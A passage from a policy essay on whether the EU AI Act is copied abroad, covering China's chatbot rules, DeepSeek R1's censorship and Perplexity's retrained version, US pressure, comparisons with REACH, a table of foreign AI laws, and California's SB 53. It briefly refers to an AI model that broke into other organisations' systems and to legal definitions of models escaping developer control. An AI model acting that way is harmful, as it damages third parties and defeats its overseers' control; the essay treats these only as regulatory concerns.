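China adopted binding rules for generative AI before the EU did. Since the rules took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot able to influence public opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". In practice, companies need official clearance before launch, so the Chinese system is closer to the EU's treatment of GM crops than to the AI Act. Officials had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

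A Chinese technical document from 2024 tells companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. China deals with weapons and loss of control mainly in a voluntary framework. A government that wants to control what chatbots say could learn a lot from the Chinese rules, but one worried about catastrophic accidents would find more binding detail in the European rules. The two sets of rules therefore compete less directly than the American and European approaches to GM crops did.

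Chinese content rules have already reached users abroad through DeepSeek. The company trained its R1 model to refuse questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and released the same model everywhere. Anyone can download R1, and it refused these questions even when people ran it on their own computers in other countries. But in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered them, so foreign developers could remove the Chinese rule at modest cost.

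China could also obstruct European enforcement, as it did over airline emissions. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official permission. If the AI Office counts as such a body, a Chinese developer would need that permission to answer some of the Office's questions. China has not campaigned against the AI Act as publicly as the United States has against EU digital laws. Instead, in July 2025 it proposed its own forum, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. This fits Drezner's expectation, described by Bach, that agreement becomes harder as the number of great powers grows.

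### Will opposition make enforcement too costly?

Some observers think that foreign pressure has already reversed the direction of influence. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, argues that the EU's dependence on foreign technology has become a vulnerability. CEPA asked whether Europe's second thoughts about the AI Act amounted to a "Washington effect". AI also resembles GM crops in a way that favours opponents of European rules. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay on lessons for AI governance, points out that the GM industry was mostly American and grew out of research that the US government had helped to fund.

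The EU's recent conduct gives this view mixed support. It postponed parts of the AI Act, but largely for reasons within Europe. It also narrowed its supply-chain laws under pressure from business, and the United States replied that the changes did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). Concessions may therefore gain the EU little. Yet the Commission fined Google after months of American threats and sent its first formal questions to AI developers a month after Trump announced his investigation.

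The main tactic in the airline dispute was ordering airlines to ignore European rules. The administration has threatened Europe, but it has not so far ordered American developers to ignore the AI Act, and developers with valuable European sales have little reason to ask for such an order.

The opposing view is that AI accidents and worried voters are changing American politics. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had already called for "pacing" frontier models in September (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She later said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Virkkunen is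 pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders.

In *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, Echikson and Bologa (2026) see the Democratic majorities as potential partners for Europe on technology rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to remain a patchwork but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. The change from Gore's policy to Powell's suggests that American opposition to European rules depends partly on who is in power.

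But in that case the White House had changed hands. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and he needs no new vote in Congress to impose tariffs under Section 301. Anger about data centres may also have more to do with electricity bills than with the safety of models. The EU can't assume that Democrats will side with it against American companies either, since Obama signed the law on airline emissions. Europeans also have reservations about working with the Trump administration. In November 2026 they resisted its plan to strengthen an American-led AI alliance, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

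American opposition will probably limit some kinds of enforcement more than others. Questions about incidents and demands for documents place little burden on American companies, and Washington would find it awkward to defend secrecy about a model that had broken into other organisations' systems. A large fine, or an order to withdraw a leading American model, would be much more likely to bring retaliation. The Commission could take such a step more safely after another serious accident, particularly one that also harmed Americans.

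## Why other governments copy EU rules or decline to

American pressure can discourage a government from copying European law, but many governments would have little reason to copy it anyway. Premise 6 of the argument for global spread is that other governments gain by copying. How much they gain depends mostly on what their companies sell in Europe and what the EU offers in return for copying.

### What a government can gain

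A country whose factories export to Europe has the most obvious reason to copy a European rule, because the factories already meet it and a conflicting national rule would give them a second set of requirements. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to spread among the EU's close trading partners for this reason.

Exporters may also lobby for the rule at home, as Vogel argued. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies that comply with EU AI rules will lobby for similar rules in Guatemala. But Guatemala would need enough companies selling AI in Europe to influence its government. The American chemical industry had large European sales but still opposed an American version of REACH.

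A government can also copy a law to save work. Many ministries lack the specialists needed to draft rules for a new technology. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this would be the main way the AI Act spread, because the EU legislated early on questions that other governments also faced. They noted that New Zealand's AI principles explicitly drew on the EU's ethics guidelines, although principles burden a government much less than a binding law does.

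The AI Act is harder to reuse than it looks, because it leaves many harms to other European laws. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* checked the Act against nine kinds of malicious use and judged that it covered only one, state surveillance, extensively. The EU deals with fraud and cyberattacks largely through older laws, and a country that copied the Act alone would not get those protections. The paper somewhat understates the coverage of frontier models, since it treats biological weapons as covered only in general terms, although the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess that risk. But a foreign legislature would have to copy the Code as well to get that coverage.

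Treaties can spread European ideas abroad, as the Cartagena Protocol did for precaution. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the only binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. According to Schwab and colleagues, the treaty deals with AI in general and creates no duties specific to general-purpose models.

The EU has the most influence when it attaches conditions to something another country wants. Candidates for membership have to adopt EU law. Norway takes part in the single market without being a member, and CEPA reports that it is incorporating the AI Act into its own legislation. The GDPR offers a smaller reward. Companies can transfer Europeans' personal data more easily to countries whose privacy laws the Commission considers adequate, so a government can help its companies by passing a similar law. The AI Act offers no such reward,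 because a Korean developer has to meet the Act's duties to sell in Europe whatever Korean law requires. The GDPR's success abroad is therefore a poor guide to how many governments will copy the AI Act.

### A statistical test on REACH

Cha and Koo (2020), in *Who Embraces Technical Barriers to Trade?*, tested three explanations for why some countries brought their chemical rules closer to REACH than others did. The explanations were competition for export markets, ties through intergovernmental institutions, and communication across borders, through which officials learn how a foreign law works.

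In a random-effects ordered logistic regression, communication and export competition both had strong statistical support, while the effect of intergovernmental institutions was not significant. This kind of model sorts countries into ranked categories, such as little, partial or close alignment, and estimates how each factor changes the odds of being in a higher one. The random effects allow for lasting differences between countries that the other variables do not capture.

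The result fits the cases of South Korea and the United States. South Korea exports heavily and borrowed much of REACH. American chemical companies sold only a small share of their output in the EU, so competition for European customers put little pressure on Congress. But the study shows only an association, and countries that compete for European customers may differ from others in ways that also make them regulate chemicals more strictly. Institutions can also matter in individual cases, even if their average effect is weak. Turkey copied REACH partly because of its customs union with the EU.

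Few countries outside the United States and China have companies that sell frontier AI models in Europe, so most governments have no exporters pressing them to copy EU rules. Their ministries can still read the AI Act and borrow from it. We should therefore expect these governments to draft laws that resemble the Act and then struggle to pass them.

### AI laws in force and pending

This is roughly what has happened. The table shows where the foreign bills stood at the end of July 2026. A law on uses covers applications of AI such as hiring or lending, while a law on frontier models covers the most capable models regardless of use.

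| Law or bill | Status | What it regulates | Evidence of a link to the EU text |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024; in force since January 2026 | Uses, and models above 10^26 operations | Similar risk language and a computing threshold, but ten times the EU's |
| Japan: AI promotion act | Passed May 2025; fully in force since September 2025 | Neither; it promotes AI and has no fines | None |
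| Vietnam: AI law | Passed December 2025; in force since March 2026 | Mostly uses, by level of risk | Similar risk levels, which are weak evidence alone |
| Peru: AI law | Passed 2023 | Uses | CEPA sees an echo of the EU's design |
| Brazil: Bill 2338 of 2023 | Senate approved it in December 2024; pending in the lower house | Mostly uses | Legislators openly drew on the EU's proposal |
| Chile: AI bill of 2024 | Pending | Mostly uses | An expert called the government's text closely modelled on the Act |
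| Kenya: AI bill of 2026 | Pending | AI systems, with duties on providers | Similar duties |
| Nigeria: digital economy bill of 2025 | Pending | AI systems, with duties on providers | Similar duties |
| California: SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Frontier models | Weak; its threshold matches an earlier American one |
| New York: RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Frontier models | Follows California |

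Some of the best documentary evidence of European influence comes from Brazil. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the legislator in charge of an earlier AI bill said the EU's efforts were the main inspiration for changes to it. The Senate then asked a commission to draft a new text and consider the European rules. The resulting bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does. CEPA notes that industry opposition had already weakened some of the bill's provisions on high-risk systems. Until the bill passes, it is evidence only of Brazilian interest in copying the EU rules.

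South Korea passed an AI law, but it is much lighter than the EU's. CEPA points out that developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry and that outside certification is optional. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. In the EU, the maximum for a provider of general-purpose models is at least €15 million, about 700 times as much.

Governments have held back for various reasons. Chile's bill met opposition from universities, companies and campaign groups, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. Canada's bill, which resembled the EU's approach, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. A Canadian expert did not expect a general AI law to replace it, because the government's priority was to commercialise the technology. CEPA says the EU makes companies pay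 for assessments and documents before launch, whereas Britain and Japan let them release a product and watch what happens.

Switzerland has no rules for general-purpose models, which an expert reviewer attributed to its reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. If a developer sells the same model in Zurich and Munich, Swiss users can benefit from European safety tests without any Swiss law. When companies apply a rule everywhere, a government can copy it more easily but has less need to.

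### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues' mapping, published in August 2026, is more systematic. It covers the EU and nineteen countries and territories, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, chosen because none has a frontier developer. It therefore excludes the United States and China. It also omits all military rules.

The researchers searched for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and 205 cases in which a completed search found no rule. A language model helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

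Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, or fifteen without the rules that apply only in part of a country. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18. Brazil's apply mainly to courts, elections and crime, because its general AI bill has not passed. Britain has 12, all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

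The paper's summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings list one exception, Article 30 of South Korea's act. This exception is probably weak, because CEPA describes outside certification there as optional. South Korea also has binding duties to assess and manage risk. Besides the EU, it is the only jurisdiction in the study that ties such duties to a property of the model.

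The twenty jurisdictions are not a representative sample of the world. The researchers based their four areas partly on the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them most fully. The mapping also records only what the texts require, so it can't show whether anyone obeys them.

### Similar words in different laws

A foreign law can use the AI Act's vocabulary and still require little of a developer. "Risk assessment" may be a legal duty for the company that trained the model in one country, and only a suggestion to government offices that use the model in another. In the mapping, 181 provisions are recommendations, and more than half of those are backed only by the authority of the body that published them.

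The EU and South Korea both use computing thresholds to regulate AI models, but their rules differ in more than the number. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and a provider whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model is an exception. South Korea's threshold is 10^26, and the model must also be state of the art and pose sufficiently severe risks. A cluster of 10,000 chips that passes the EU's threshold in 29 days would need about 290 days to pass South Korea's. A model trained on that cluster for six months would therefore have extra duties in the EU but not the corresponding ones in South Korea.

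Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. They looked for a recipient, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Only three provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are European, and the third covers the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts. A developer could encounter the term "serious incident" in ten countries and still be legally required to report one only to the EU.

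Most provisions that call for safety tests do not define a failing result. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory powers over those companies.

Policies with similar wording can also have different priorities. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, note that the African Union's AI strategy shares some language with the AI Act. But while the EU sorts systems mainly by how dangerous their use is, the African Union's strategy divides risks into environmental harm, faults in AI systems, effects on society such as unemployment, and threats to African values. The environmental category covers electronic waste and the water that data centres use, and reflects Africa's experience of pollution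 from mining and oil.

Government guidance can influence companies even when it has no legal force. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI puts its licence at risk. That guidance calls for an annual outside review of AI suppliers' cybersecurity, so it could affect developers that sell to banks. A count of binding laws therefore understates how much some governments influence the use of AI, though it gives a fair idea of how few regulate its development.

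### What the forecasts got right

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that other governments would copy parts of the AI Act. They thought its requirements for high-risk systems had a good chance of becoming an international model, and that democracies might ban some of the same systems. So far the forecast has been more accurate about which rules governments would copy than about whether those rules would become law. Outside South Korea, the EU rules that other governments have taken up are those on high-risk uses, according to Schwab and colleagues, and no government has adopted the category of general-purpose models by name. Most of the texts that follow the EU closely are still bills.

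The AI Act's slow start counts against the forecast that it will spread as the GDPR did, but it is too early to call that forecast wrong. The Act is only two years old, whereas South Korea passed its chemicals act seven years after REACH, and Turkey took eleven years to adopt a real registration system. CEPA suggests that a serious accident could lead governments to copy the European text because it is available.

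The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu worry about the effects of the Act spreading. As Crum summarises their argument, the Act aims to protect fundamental rights but relies on the narrower methods of product safety law. It is much harder to test whether a recruitment system treats people unfairly than whether a toaster catches fire, especially when each decision does a little harm and the total is large. Countries that copied the Act might therefore assume they had protected rights when they had mostly required product paperwork.

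Few binding laws outside the EU copy its rules, so this has had little chance to happen. The existing duties to assess risk outside the EU mostly concern fundamental rights and general harm to society, in language that Schwab and colleagues trace to data protection law. Those texts often mention rights but rarely mention the dangerous abilities of models. The warning applies better to the pending bills, particularly Chile's. It has less force for frontier safety, because testing is better suited to finding out whether a model helps people make weapons than whether it is fair.

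Crum expects governments to watch one another and borrow selectively, with no single rule-setter. He argues that the AI Act is hard to copy because it is procedural, although other countries could easily adopt its outright bans. South Korea fits this account well because it combined European ideas about risk with a threshold first used in a US executive order of October 2023. The evidence on bans is less clear. The mapping contains 127 prohibitions, but those outside the EU are concentrated where criminal or online safety law already provided a basis, so they do not show that governments copied the EU's list. Crum's theory is also hard to disprove, since almost any partial borrowing fits it.

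Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy whose argument Schwab and colleagues describe, thinks countries without frontier AI developers should stop trying to constrain how such companies build models. He considers enforcement of the AI Act against frontier developers politically fragile, and he thinks no international agreement will bind an American government that regards AI development as a matter of sovereignty. In his view, these countries can achieve more by governing how people deploy AI.

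Of the prohibitions in the mapping, 90 concern a use of AI and only 24 concern what a system is able to do. The weakness of restricting uses is that a government can punish misuse only after it happens, whereas it can test for a dangerous ability before release. Rules on deployment also do nothing to stop someone from stealing a model from a laboratory in California.

A small country would gain little by copying the EU's rules for AI models. A developer that needs the EU market might easily give up Chile's, so a Chilean version of the rules would have much less force. Leicht is probably right about most countries acting alone. They could do more by setting common conditions for the AI their governments buy. They could also collect reports of serious incidents and share them with the AI Office, which has the power to question the developer.

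Premise 6 is therefore weak for frontier AI. Candidates for EU membership and countries in the single market have clear reasons to adopt the AI Act. Other governments can borrow its ideas about risky uses, but they gain little from copying its duties for model providers.

### California and the states that followed it

California can affect frontier developers without copying the EU, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there and would not want to leave such a large market. The state's AI law, SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

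These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

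California's SB 53 is poor evidence that the AI Act has spread through law. It resembles the EU's Code of Practice, but both drew on the companies' own earlier policies. Its computing threshold matches the American executive order's, not the EU's, and its definitions also differ from the EU's. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that the two regimes differ even on which harms count.

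For the leading American developers, California's law probably matters more than all the foreign laws modelled on the EU's. South Korea's law is the only one of these in the mapping with binding duties that depend on a model's computing power, and its fines are trivial for a large company. California's law also covers risks from models that developers use only internally, and it is doubtful whether the AI Act does.

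The EU's rules remain stronger than California's in several ways. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, whereas the EU could have fined Anthropic about $138 million in 2026. The AI Office can also order a model off the market. California mostly holds a company to what it has published, and the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. A developer that wanted to weaken its safeguards would therefore find California's rules easier to comply with than the EU's.

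Two other large states enacted frontier AI laws within ten months of California's SB 53. New York's legislature had passed a bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring the text closer to California's. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois followed with a law in July 2026. Companies that already complied in California had good reason to want other states to match it. Most governments face no similar pressure from domestic companies to copy the EU's AI Act.

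A federal law could still override all three, as the Trump administration has wanted. California also has no special leverage over Chinese developers, because their staff and computers are mostly in China and the state is just another foreign market to them, smaller than the EU.
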